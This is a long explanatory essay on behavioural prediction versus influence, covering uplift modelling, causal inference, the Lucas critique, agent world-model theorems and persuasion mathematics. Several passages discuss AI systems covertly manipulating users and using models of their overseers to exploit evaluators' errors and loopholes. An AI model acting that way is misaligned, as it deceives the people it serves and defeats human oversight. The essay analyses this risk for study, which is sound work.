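# When a better model of people becomes an ability to steer them

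## Predicting people and changing what they do

Behavioural prediction means forecasting what people will do, such as whether a customer will renew a contract, whether a citizen will vote, or how a reader will answer a question. Behavioural influence means changing what they do. Retailers, political campaigns and public agencies have long used statistical models for both. Language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of human writing, can forecast people's answers and also hold conversations with them. Either ability, prediction or influence, can exist without the other. An astronomer can predict eclipses without moving the moon, and a shop that halves its prices will sell more even if the owner knows nothing about the customers. The two are easy to confuse because a good forecaster seems to understand people, and someone who understands people seems able to influence them.

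Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, in *Prediction Policy Problems* (2015), explain the difference with two decisions about rain. A policy maker in a drought must decide whether to pay for a rain dance, and needs to know whether rain dances cause rain. Someone who sees clouds must decide whether to carry an umbrella, and needs to know only how likely rain is. Both cases fit one formula. Let X₀ be the action, Y the outcome (rain), and π the payoff, which depends on both. The gain from a little more of the action is

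dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term is the benefit of the action given the outcome that would happen anyway, and calculating it requires a forecast of Y. The second is the benefit of changing the outcome, which requires knowing how the action affects Y. The second term is zero for an umbrella, which doesn't affect the weather, and the first is zero for a rain dance, which is useful only if it brings rain.

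A forecast can be very valuable even if it is used only to prepare for an outcome, as when someone takes an umbrella because rain is forecast. Kleinberg and colleagues studied 98,090 older Americans who had a hip or knee replaced in 2010. Recovery takes months, so the operation is a painful waste for a patient who is about to die. Of the patients studied, 4.2% died between one and twelve months afterwards, and Kleinberg and colleagues used earlier insurance claims to forecast those deaths. Reallocating operations would not change how long anyone lives, but they estimated that giving those of the riskiest tenth to other eligible patients would avert 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million.

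Sales calls, campaign advertisements and public health reminders are closer to rain dances, yet organisations often plan them with umbrella forecasts. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, 2025)

 warns that institutions which pursue predictive accuracy alone may fail to improve outcomes, and may even harm the people they mean to help.

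### One hundred customers

Suppose a company has 100 customers whose contracts are about to run out, and it can either phone each one or leave them alone. Y(1) is what a customer would do after a call, and Y(0) is what the same customer would do without one, with 1 meaning renew and 0 meaning leave. The *treatment effect* of the call is Y(1) − Y(0). There are four possible types of customer, and Stochastic Solutions' *Generating Incremental Sales*, a 2007 marketing paper, gives them the names in the table.

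| Type | Customers | Y(0) | Y(1) | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure Things | 40 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lost Causes | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Persuadables | 10 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Sleeping Dogs | 5 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

If the company calls nobody, the Sure Things and the Sleeping Dogs renew, 45 customers in all. If it calls everybody, it gains the 10 Persuadables but loses the 5 Sleeping Dogs, so 50 renew. If it calls only the Persuadables, 55 renew, which is the most possible.

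*Outcome accuracy* is how well a model forecasts what people will do if nobody changes anything about their situation. With a perfectly accurate model of this kind, the company could list the 55 customers who will leave without a call. Calling everyone on the list would bring renewals to 55, because the list leaves out the Sleeping Dogs, but 45 of the calls would go to Lost Causes. Further work on the forecast would not help the company separate Lost Causes from Persuadables, since both groups leave if they aren't called. If the company had time for only ten calls and picked customers at random from the list, it would reach about two Persuadables and end up with about 47 renewals.

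*Effect accuracy* is how well a model forecasts treatment effects, measured by the correlation between forecast and true effects. The correlation is 1 when the two rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relation. If the company uses a forecast of leaving to estimate how much a call will help, the correlation in this example is 0.38, even though the model is never wrong about who leaves.

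*Steering* means moving people's choices or beliefs toward a target set in advance, compared with what they would otherwise have been. *Conversion* happens when improving a model of people lets a system that uses it steer them more. Ten calls to customers picked at random from all 100 produce, on average, half an extra renewal. Ten calls to people on the list of leavers produce nearly two, and ten calls to the Persuadables produce ten. So even plain forecasting leads to some conversion here, though most of the gain comes from knowing how a call affects each customer.

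Even the small gain can disappear with real customers, who have probabilities instead of fixed types. Stochastic Solutions points out that customers at high risk of leaving are often already dissatisfied, so a call meant to keep them may prompt them to leave.

The larger difficulty is that nobody can observe the last column of the table, because the company either calls a customer or doesn't, and sees only that outcome. If it called a random half of its customers, then with enough customers in these proportions it would find that 50% of those it called renewed and 45% of the others did. That gives the average effect, five percentage points, but not the mix of types. A population of 45 Sure Things, 5 Persuadables and 50 Lost Causes would produce the same two percentages, and the best choice of whom to call would yield 50 renewals. A population of 50 Persuadables, 45 Sleeping Dogs and 5 Lost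 Causes would also produce them, but the best choice would yield 95. Analysts use uplift modelling to narrow this down, looking for customer characteristics that go with larger or smaller effects.

Stochastic Solutions describes a North American bank that used a predictive model to choose who should get a mailing. In a first, untargeted mailing, about 1.1% of the customers who got the offer bought the product, against 0.9% of a control group. The bank then built a model of who would buy after a mailing and wrote to the 30% with the highest scores. Those customers bought no more than similar customers who received nothing, because the model had picked people who would have bought anyway. The bank lost $540,000 per million mailings. Stochastic Solutions sells advice on uplift modelling and altered the figures slightly for confidentiality, so the case shows that this failure can happen, but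 not how often.

There is similar evidence from other settings. *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"* (Grewal, 2019) describes Eva Ascarza's simulations with field data from a wireless provider and a membership organisation. In these simulations, choosing customers by their response to an offer prevented more departures than choosing them by their risk of leaving. When New York students received reminders to apply for financial aid, focusing on those least likely to apply would have meant "pursuing exactly the wrong people", Jann Spiess of Stanford told Walsh (2024) in *A.I. Can Help "Personalize" Policies to Reach the Right People*.

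### Two explanations of the same figures

A forecast can also mislead about the average effect. Suppose half of a population sees an advertisement, and 80% of those who see it buy the product, compared with 20% of those who don't. If X is seeing the advertisement and Y is buying, then P(Y|X), the probability of Y given X, is the share of buyers among people who happened to see it, which is 80%. P(Y|do(X)) is the share who would buy if someone showed the advertisement to everyone.

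One explanation is that the advertisement causes people to buy, and that those who saw it are otherwise just like those who did not. Showing it to everyone would then raise the share of the population that buys from 50% to 80%, and P(Y|do(X)) would equal P(Y|X).

On the other, prior interest causes people both to see the advertisement and to buy. Half of the people were already interested in the product. They visit the sites where the advertisement runs, and 80% of them would buy with or without it. The uninterested half never see it, and 20% of them buy. Showing the advertisement to everyone leaves the share who buy at 50%.

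Both explanations produce the same records, so forecasts from those records are equally good under either. Predicting that everyone who saw the advertisement will buy and that nobody else will is right four times in five. A million more records of the same sort would not help anyone choose between the explanations. The records do limit how many people could buy if everyone saw the advertisement. Buyers who saw it make up 40% of the population, and nobody has observed how the other half would react to it. The total would be between 40%, if none of that half bought, and 90%, if all of them did. To find the actual figure, an advertiser can decide by coin toss who sees the advertisement, so that prior interest doesn't affect who sees it.

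Even a randomised experiment can mislead when an advertising platform handles the delivery. *The A-B Test Deception* describes how targeting algorithms send each version of an advertisement to its own optimised mix of users, so a difference in sales may come from the audience instead of the wording.

Researchers have argued over how to interpret field studies of psychological targeting, the practice of matching messages to people's personalities. In *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) objected that Facebook's delivery algorithm might explain results that Matz and colleagues had credited to the personality match in studies published the year before. In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues agreed that such algorithms can threaten the validity of field studies in general, but thought them unlikely to explain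 the pattern in their own data.

### Two expectations

Steering is a neutral term here, and it includes a doctor persuading a patient to take a medicine. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses "AI manipulation" only for the narrower case where an AI system covertly steers a user toward an objective the user cannot see. Manipulation is people's main worry about systems that model humans well.

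Kumar and Garrabrant warn in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." Design space is the range of systems that engineers might build, with similar designs close together. Engineers who try to build a system with an accurate model of people may therefore, by mistake, build one that uses the model against them. The model would help the system predict which errors its overseers will make, which loopholes they will miss, and how they will respond to different things it might do.

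Their other argument does not depend on a bug. An AI system might design a city's transport network, with human experts judging the result. If the system has no model of people, a design that looks good to the experts probably is good. But if it can predict their approval, its design may reflect what looks good more than what works, so the experts' judgement is no longer an independent check. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers. As the student's score rises, it becomes a worse measure of how well they understand the subject.

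A forecast of how people will respond to the system's own behaviour is already a forecast of effects, P(Y|do(X)). In the transport case, the system writes the proposal that the experts read. If their approval depends on little besides the proposal, a system that can forecast approval is close to being able to produce it. A model trained only on observations of who buys what is less able to steer people, as the advertising example shows. Kumar and Garrabrant do not call their arguments decisive, and they concede that useful systems without human models are hard to build. They also expected AI trained on human text and video to be much more likely to develop such models than AI trained in an artificial virtual world.

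Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, raises a more recent version of the worry in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He fears "a personalized AI agent that gets to know you over years" and uses that knowledge to shape all of a person's opinions. He points to "AI psychosis" and "AI girlfriends" as signs that present models already have a strong psychological influence on some people. Those cases bear on whether AI can influence people, but they do not establish that the influence comes from knowing the person well, which is what matters for whether a better model of people becomes an ability to steer them.

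The sceptical view took shape in the dispute over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used Facebook data to predict voters' personalities and worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. Its chief executive had described its persuasion targets as people who would vote but whose choice the campaign could not predict. Hersh (2018) told the US Senate in *Written Testimony of Eitan Hersh* that this definition has almost nothing to do with who is persuadable. He described a persuadable voter as "someone whose opinions will change based on hearing or reading new information". In the terms used here, the firm mistook its own uncertainty about an outcome for a treatment effect.

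Hersh, a political scientist, also doubted the forecasts. Campaign models that predict which voters are black or Hispanic are wrong about 25–30% of the time, and personality ought to be harder to predict than race. Extra data may also add little. Boat owners lean Republican, but a campaign that knows a voter is a 55-year-old white man in a wealthy, Republican-leaning seaside town can already guess his party. In experiments by Hersh and Brian Schaffner, voters who received a message aimed at another group penalised the candidate, often enough to cancel the gains from correct targeting.

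Learning what persuades voters is harder still. Public records show whether someone voted, so campaigns can find out which reminders bring people to the polls. But because the ballot is secret, campaigns can't see whether a message changed anyone's choice. The effect of a message also fades quickly, and a person who is open to persuasion one day may not be the next.

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) searched the firm's computers and supported part of this in a 2020 letter to Parliament. It found mostly common methods and freely available software, and judged that the models were probably much less accurate on new people than on the people whose data was used to build them. Some of the firm's own staff doubted the predictions. But the ICO was investigating the handling of personal data and did not measure whether any advertisement changed a vote. Hersh knew of no experimental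 evidence that the firm's methods worked, but attached "a high degree of uncertainty" to the conclusion and expected new firms to try harder.

*Risks from AI persuasion* calls the impact of persuasion through social media "probably overblown" and offers an evolutionary reason why people should not be easy for strangers to manipulate. But it also says that progress in generating text and video could plausibly make short persuasive encounters much more effective.

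Hersh was criticising a firm that forecast the wrong quantity from weak data and had little chance to learn which messages worked. Kumar and Garrabrant had in mind a system that accurately forecasts how people will react to its own conduct. The two sides disagree about whether better models of people also tend to be better at predicting those reactions. If they are, each improvement in modelling should let a system with a fixed target move people further. If the sceptics are right, forecasts can keep improving for years while the system's influence on people hardly grows.

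## How a system learns the effects of its own actions on people

A better model of people may or may not forecast how they will react to the system using it, depending on what the model has learned from. Ordinary records of behaviour are a poor source. The difficulty of telling from them whether an advertisement caused people to buy is one instance of a general result. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in sorting questions into three layers. *Seeing* covers which things occur together, such as how often people who take a drug survive. *Doing* covers what would happen if everyone were given the drug. *Imagining* covers what would have happened to a patient who took the drug and died if that patient had not taken it.

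Their causal hierarchy theorem is that complete knowledge of one layer almost never settles every question in the layer above. "Almost never" means that if someone drew a set of causal mechanisms at random from all the possible ones, using any smooth probability distribution, the chance of drawing an exception would be zero. There are no exceptions between seeing and doing. For every set of mechanisms, there is another that produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention. As with the advertisement, neither more records nor more computing power would help anyone tell the two apart.

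Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with a drug that seems to save lives. Of the patients who take it, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. Yet only 25% would survive if doctors gave it to everyone, compared with 40% if they gave it to nobody. A quarter of the patients are naturally resistant to the disease. All of them survive if they take the drug, and everyone else who takes it dies. Resistant patients usually have high blood pressure, and doctors mostly prescribe the drug for high blood pressure, so it goes mainly to the people it helps. A forecaster would be right to expect a patient on the drug to survive, but a health official who gave it to everyone because of that forecast would cause many deaths.

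Assumptions can close the gap. Suppose the records include blood pressure, and an analyst assumes that doctors decided by blood pressure and otherwise by chance. The analyst can then compare treated and untreated patients within each blood pressure group. Among the 24% of patients with high blood pressure, all survive with the drug and 70% survive without it. Among the rest, about 2% survive with it and 31% without it. Averaging the two groups, weighted by size, gives the correct overall survival rates of 25% with the drug and 40% without it. But the analyst can't confirm the assumption from the records. If doctors also considered how ill a patient looked, and nobody recorded it, the same calculation could be badly wrong.

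### When people respond to the policy itself

An effect that an economist has measured correctly may still change once a government relies on it. Robert Lucas made this argument, now called the Lucas critique, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Governments at the time used large statistical models both to forecast the economy and to compare policies. Lucas accepted that the models' short-term forecasts were good, but argued that this was no evidence that their policy comparisons were right.

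The models had the form

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

where y is the state of the economy, x is policy, ε is random shocks and θ is a set of numbers estimated from past data, such as the share of extra income that households spend. To compare policies, economists changed x and left θ alone. But θ summarises people's decisions, and people decide partly by what they expect the government to do. A new policy changes what they expect, so θ changes too.

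One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy machines. The standard estimate of its effect assumed that firms thought the credit was permanent. Governments wanted to use such credits temporarily, against recessions, and a firm that expects a credit to end soon will hurry to buy. In Lucas's model, the effect of switching the credit on is proportional to

1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ)

Here r is the yearly cost of capital, which Lucas set at 0.14, and δ is the share of a machine that wears out each year, which he set at 0.15. The probability of a credit next year is p if there is one now and q if there is none. A permanent credit that nobody expected has p = 1 and q = 0, so the expression equals 0.29. A credit that is typically absent for five years and then lasts for one has p = 0 and q = 0.2, so the expression equals 1.31, about 4.5 times as much. Lucas thought that a more realistic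 model would make the ratio somewhat smaller.

A regularity can also vanish when someone tries to use it. In another of Lucas's examples, producers see the price of their own goods rise and can't tell at first whether all prices are rising. They produce more, so output and inflation rise together in the data. If the government then keeps inflation permanently higher, producers come to expect it and output returns to its usual path. Keynesian economists replied that Lucas's critique explained little of the inflation and unemployment of the 1970s, which challenges its practical importance more than its logic.

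The same thing could happen to a system that steers people, if they notice what it does and have a reason to adjust. Shoppers who learn that a website sends a discount to anyone who abandons a full basket may start abandoning baskets. Lucas concluded that policy makers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence", because responses are predictable only when both sides understand the policy in the same way. A system that steers covertly can't do this, so its predictions stay reliable only if people don't notice the steering or don't care enough to change.

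### Four sources of knowledge about effects

A randomised trial, like the advertiser's coin toss, measures the effect of a message directly, but it assumes that people who get the message don't influence those who don't get it, and that the people the system deals with later resemble those in the trial. Lucas's critique also applies, since a one-month trial of a discount measures how people respond to a discount they may expect to end.

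Sometimes an accident can replace the coin toss. If a fault cuts off a company's phone lines in half of a city, the company can compare renewals in the two halves. This natural experiment works only if the fault did not coincide with anything else that affects renewals, such as a rival's sales campaign. Natural experiments can also answer part of Lucas's objection. *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* (McKay and Wolf, 2023) considers a broad family of economic models with linear responses. In those models, the measured effects of surprise policy changes and of news about future policy are enough to predict the effects of a different policy rule.

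A system can also learn by trial and error, for example by trying several wordings of an offer and keeping those that sell. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) points out that this kind of learning can produce well-adapted behaviour without any explicit internal model. So a system that only counts which messages work may steer people while knowing very little about them. It needs prompt feedback, and people whose reactions stay much the same from one attempt to the next. It also needs its choices not to be linked to a cause of the result that it can't see. If a shop happens to send its discounts on paydays, and the system has no record of paydays, it will credit the discounts with purchases that people would have made anyway.

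Trial and error can also leave a wrong belief uncorrected. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) analyses an agent that chooses the best action according to its causal beliefs and then sees results that fit them, so it has no reason to revise those beliefs even if they are wrong. This could happen to the company with 100 customers. If it calls all of them, 50 renew. Without calls, 45 would have renewed, but a manager who believes the number is only 20 sees nothing to contradict that belief. To find the mistake, the company would have to leave some customers uncalled, which the manager expects to reduce renewals.

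Language models can learn from what people have written about the effects of actions, a source that earlier statistical models lacked. Their training text includes reports of experiments as well as sales manuals and advice columns. A statement that a reminder letter raised attendance by five percentage points describes the effect of an intervention, even though the model only reads it. The causal hierarchy theorem doesn't rule out learning from such reports, because the people who ran the trial had already intervened. But the reports must be accurate, which is doubtful where journals prefer striking results. The model must also distinguish experiments from claims based on correlation, and the old result must hold for the new action and the new people. Richens and Everitt (2024) noted in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that large models did very well on tests of causal reasoning,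 but that researchers disagreed about whether the models were really reasoning causally.

### What good performance implies about an agent's knowledge

Richens and Everitt asked what an agent must know if it performs well. Their agent observes some facts about its environment, makes a decision and receives a payoff. Someone then changes the environment, for instance by fixing one of its variables at a new value, and tells the agent what has changed. The agent has to decide well without practice. Its *regret* is the difference between the average payoff it gets and the best average payoff it could have got.

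Suppose an agent has no regret after any such change to any variable, or after any random mixture of changes. Richens and Everitt proved that, except in finely tuned environments, an outsider could then use the agent's decisions alone to reconstruct the causal relations among all the variables that affect the payoff. If the agent has a little regret, the reconstruction is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the regret.

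The proof relies on the points at which the agent changes its decision. The outsider asks what the agent would do if a certain change had a 10% chance of happening, then 20%, and so on. The probability at which the agent switches shows how much the change matters to the payoffs, and with enough of these switching points the outsider can work out the causal relations. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received some treatment. The doctor can't experiment on them, so he or she must already know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

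This theorem covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, such as whether to carry an umbrella, which does not change the weather. Richens and Everitt expected it to extend to decisions that do affect the environment, and *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) credits Ceriscioli and Mohan with such an extension in 2025.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied agents that act on their environment over many steps. The environment has a finite number of states, which the agent can see, and a given action in a given state always has the same probability P of leading to a particular next state. The agent receives goals that consist of up to n smaller goals in sequence. For every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An outsider who sees how the agent responds to different goals can then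 estimate each P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example, suppose an agent can phone an undecided customer as often as it likes under the same conditions. The outsider gives it a goal that it can meet either by getting at most 30 renewals from its next 100 calls or by getting more than 30, and it must commit to one of these before it starts. A competent agent will choose the likelier one, so the outsider can raise the threshold until the agent switches and learn roughly how likely a call is to succeed. If the true probability is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the formula gives a maximum error of 0.23 when n is 10 and 0.07 when n is 100. In simulations with 20 states and five actions, the estimates were accurate on average even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

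The theorem requires goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the immediate result of its next action, even when its choices don't let us usefully narrow down any of the probabilities. A system that pursues only the next click could therefore be very good at getting clicks without having learned how likely people are to react in any particular way.

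Later work relaxes some of the conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can't fully see. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) shows that an agent needs only good average performance, not competence at every goal. But it also notes that when an agent sees only part of its environment, different hidden workings can produce the same behaviour on every goal of limited length, so finding the true ones takes further assumptions. This limit applies to models of people, whose moods and intentions are hidden from the agent.

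### Why the theorems do not settle the case of any particular system

The theorems assume an agent that performs well across a very wide range of changes or goals, so they don't establish that today's AI systems must have causal models of people. To apply the 2025 theorem to people, someone would first have to show that a system can reliably bring about long sequences of changes in what people do, and a system that can do that can already steer them.

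Skill at programming does not imply a model of customers, because, as Nayebi observes, no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent represents distinctions its goals never test. According to *World Models in Pieces* (2026), general agents are typically close to optimal only at certain critical steps, so a model recovered from their behaviour may be accurate there and unreliable elsewhere. The 2025 theorem also assumes that an action's possible effects always have the same probabilities, which Lucas argued is false when people learn what to expect.

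Richens and colleagues add that their proof shows that an agent's choices encode a model, but not that the agent uses that model to plan. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) describes the world models of current language-model agents as implicit and fragmented, spread across prompts, model weights, tools and the surrounding software.

In the other direction, Richens and Everitt proved that anyone with an approximately correct causal model can find decisions with low regret, again for decisions that don't affect the environment. Richens and colleagues claim more broadly that an accurate model of how an environment responds can be used to pursue any well-defined objective in it. If they are right, an accurate causal model of people would give a system the ability to steer them, at least if the system can plan well. It is uncertain whether AI systems will acquire such a model.

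### Whether scale closes the gap

Models may learn how their actions affect people simply by getting bigger. Their training text includes novels and forum arguments, which show how people respond to one another, and reports of experimental trials, which state effects directly. A model can't predict all of this from a single correlation, because a pattern that holds in one setting can fail in another. Richens and Everitt suggest that training across many environments rewards an agent for learning causal relations, since it can't adapt to new environments without them.

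Li and colleagues trained a language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and the model developed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered this representation, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions unlike those in its training. If a model can learn about the board by predicting moves, it might learn how people react by predicting conversation.

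The causal hierarchy theorem does not refute this argument, because the text includes the results of interventions. But the theorem does limit what scale can achieve. A larger model may extract more of the causal knowledge in its training text, but it can't recover effects that the text leaves undetermined. Richens and Everitt make the same qualification about training data in general. Othello is an easy case, since the moves fully determine the board. In a forum argument, the writer chose what to say and the people who replied chose to reply, so the text mixes effects with selection, much as sales records do. The text is likely to be least informative about untried messages and private individuals. Richens and colleagues expect that an agent will have to learn partly by interacting with the environment when it can't feasibly learn a model beforehand.

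Researchers could test the argument from scale by asking models that differ only in size to forecast randomised experiments whose results came out after the models' training ended. If scale is enough, larger models should have higher effect accuracy, even for treatments unlike any in the published literature. Cases like the drug would be especially informative, because the association in the records points the opposite way from the effect. It would count strongly against the argument if larger models kept getting better at forecasting what people do when left alone, but no better at forecasting effects. It would also count against the argument if their advantage disappeared for new kinds of treatment.

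Researchers have asked language models to forecast the results of experiments, but in most of these experiments people encountered the treatment only once. A harder test would be to forecast the effect after people have had several months to get used to the treatment and work out what it is for.

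## How much influence a better model can add

Suppose a campaign has ten advertisements and can afford to run only one. A model forecasts how much each would sway voters, and the campaign runs the one with the highest forecast. The model's value depends on how much better that advertisement does than one picked at random.

Let the true effects of K possible actions be independent draws from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with average μ and standard deviation σ. The standard deviation measures how far effects typically lie from their average. Let ρ be the model's effect accuracy, the correlation between its forecasts and the true effects. If the forecast for an action lies z standard deviations above the average forecast, the expected true effect of that action is

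μ + ρσz

With a perfect model, ρ is 1 and an action with a high forecast has an equally high effect. With ρ at 0.2, only a fifth of the apparent advantage is real, on average. The campaign picks the highest of K forecasts. On average that forecast lies m standard deviations above the mean, where m is the expected maximum of K draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An advertisement picked at random has an expected effect of μ, so

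gain from the model = ρσm

For ten actions, m is 1.54. If σ is 1.5 percentage points, the gain is 0.46 points when ρ is 0.2 and 1.85 points when ρ is 0.8.

Having more options also helps, but each added option helps less. The value of m is 0.56 for two actions, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. If a campaign had a language model write 1,000 advertisements and chose among them with ρ at 0.2, it would gain 0.97 points, about half of what it would gain by choosing among ten with ρ at 0.8.

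The gain is zero if σ is zero, which happens when no action moves anyone or when all actions work equally well. If ten versions of a reminder letter would each raise attendance at a clinic by five points, the clinic can influence its patients a good deal, but no model can help it choose a letter.

The formula assumes that the options' effects are independent and follow a bell curve. Ten versions of the same advertisement aren't independent, and their effects will differ less than those of ten unrelated ones. If nine messages do nothing and one works extremely well, the effects don't follow a bell curve and the formula can be far off. The correlation must also hold among the options the campaign is actually choosing between, since a model that can tell good advertisements from terrible ones may be useless for ranking ten finalists. The formula also measures the gain over choosing at random,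 which few organisations do. If a campaign's staff already choose with an accuracy of 0.4, a model with an accuracy of 0.5 adds 0.23 points in the example, because only the difference in ρ counts.

### How much real advertisements differ

*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) estimated σ for real political advertising from 146 experiments that Democratic and other left-leaning American campaigns ran through the testing company Swayable in 2018 and 2020. The experiments tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 respondents. The archive was complete, so campaigns could not hold back disappointing results. In the table, "down-ballot" means races below the presidency, and the last two columns apply the selection formula to a choice among ten advertisements. All figures are percentage points of vote choice, which the surveys measured right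 after people saw the advertisement.

| Races | Average effect | Spread of true effects (σ) | Gain at ρ = 0.2 | Gain at ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 down-ballot | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.43 | 1.72 |
| 2020 down-ballot | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| 2020 presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.37 |

*Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects the first spread from the article's 1.5 points to 1.4. The σ of 1.5 in the worked example is therefore near the top of the spreads available to these campaigns. In the presidential race, even a campaign using a perfect model to choose among ten advertisements would have gained less than half a point.

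Hewitt and colleagues estimated that advertisements' effects in the 2020 down-ballot races were roughly a hundredth of their effects in surveys. If the differences between advertisements shrink in the same proportion, choosing one with ρ at 0.8 instead of at random would win over about six more voters in every 100,000. Even so, they found in simulations that a campaign showing its advertisements to millions of people could decide a close election by choosing an above-average one.

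They also tested whether anyone could have forecast the effects from theory. Research assistants coded each advertisement for features that scholars or consultants believe to matter, such as its tone, who delivers the message and whether it offers facts. These features accounted for between 0 and 39% of the variation in effects on vote choice, depending on the election. Since the share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, 39% corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6. But that ρ comes from fitting results that were already known, and features that went with stronger effects in 2018 did not in 2020. A campaign that relied on what had worked in the previous election would have had a much lower ρ.

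The alternative is to test the advertisements. A test measures each effect with some error, and if s is the standard deviation of that error, the accuracy of choosing by test results is

ρ = σ / √(σ² + s²)

A small spread therefore reduces the gain in two ways, since the best advertisement beats the others by less and is harder to identify. With s at one point, testing ten advertisements gains 1.75 points when σ is 1.4, but only 0.13 points when σ is 0.3, so reducing the spread less than fivefold reduces the gain about thirteenfold. Even so, the simulations by Hewitt and colleagues suggest that campaigns should often spend more than a tenth of their media budget on experiments. They add that this favours rich campaigns, which can show the winning advertisement to more people.

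### When it helps to know the individual

So far the campaign has shown everyone the same advertisement. It could do this with a *general model*, which describes how people respond on average. A *personal model* describes how one particular person differs from that average. To see what the second can add, split the effect of action i on person p into four parts:

effect = μ + aᵢ + bₚ + cᵢₚ

Here aᵢ is how much better than average the action works on people in general, and bₚ is how much easier than average the person is to influence, whatever the action. cᵢₚ is how well this action suits this person in particular.

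When the campaign decides what to show someone, bₚ makes no difference, because it raises or lowers all ten effects equally. It helps the campaign decide whom to approach when there isn't enough money to approach everyone, as with the company that could make only ten calls. The general model already supplies aᵢ, so a personal model improves the choice of what to say only through cᵢₚ, and only when cᵢₚ is large enough to change which action is best. Suppose one message moves young voters by three points and old voters by one, and another moves young voters by two points and old voters by none. The first message is better for both groups, even though they respond very differently, so knowing a voter's age doesn't help the campaign choose between the messages.

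Suppose aᵢ has a standard deviation of 1.2 points across actions, and cᵢₚ has a standard deviation of 0.9. With a perfect general model, choosing among ten actions gains 1.2 × 1.54, or 1.85 points. Adding a perfect personal model raises the relevant standard deviation to √(1.2² + 0.9²) = 1.5 and the gain to 2.31 points, so the personal model adds 0.46 points.

A weak personal model whose forecasts of cᵢₚ correlate at 0.3 with the truth adds only 0.05 points, about a tenth of what a perfect one would add. The general model already determines most of the choices, and weak evidence about a person is rarely a good reason to change them. If the general model had no predictive value, the same forecasts would add 0.42 points. Personal data is therefore most useful to someone who doesn't yet know what works on most people.

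A common explanation for small average effects is that a message works well on some people and badly on others. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested this in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context*. They ran 59 experiments over successive weeks of the 2016 American presidential campaign, testing 49 advertisements on 34,000 people. The effects stayed small regardless of the sender, the content or the viewer's party, so a campaign would gain little by matching such advertisements to voters' parties. Individuals could still differ in ways that party doesn't capture, and the study didn't test advertisements written for a single viewer.

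### A persuader and a rational judge

In the selection formula, a slightly more accurate model is always slightly more useful, but this need not hold when the other person acts only if they are convinced enough. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants just verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but must report the outcome honestly. The judge knows the investigation's design, updates her beliefs correctly, and convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

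In a hypothetical example, a judge tries 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 70 innocent. Without an investigation she acquits everyone, and with one that always finds the truth she convicts 30. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the innocent ones. Half of those 60 defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all. She does so knowing that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor chose the investigation to produce convictions. She gets 70 verdicts right, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone.

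No investigation can do better. Suppose the judge convicts when her belief in guilt is at least t. Her beliefs across all cases must average 0.3, because evidence that raises her belief in some cases has to lower it in others. If she convicts in a share p of cases, those cases alone contribute at least p × t to the average. So p × t can't exceed 0.3, and the highest possible conviction rate is

0.3 / t

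The prosecutor can win a conviction at most 60% of the time if the judge's standard of proof, t, is 0.5, and at most 50% of the time if t is 0.6. Once the prosecutor knows t, learning more about the judge's standard of proof doesn't raise the chance of conviction.

Now suppose the prosecutor thinks t is 0.5 and it is really 0.6. His investigation raises the judge's belief in guilt to only 0.5 in the 60 cases where it points to guilt, so she acquits all 100 defendants. His error of 0.1 loses him all 50 convictions that the right design would have won. If he instead designs for 0.6 and t is really 0.5, he loses only 10 convictions, getting 50 instead of 60.

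In *Wrongful Conviction, Persuasion and Loss Aversion*, Robertson (2018) gives a reason why a prosecutor might underestimate how sure a judge must be to convict. The judge may mind convicting an innocent person more than she values a just verdict. Using an average of published estimates of how much more losses weigh than gains, Robertson calculates that she would convict only if she thought the probability of guilt was at least 15/19, or about 0.79. The highest conviction rate the prosecutor can achieve then falls to 38%. A prosecutor who underestimates her aversion to wrongful convictions fails to persuade her.

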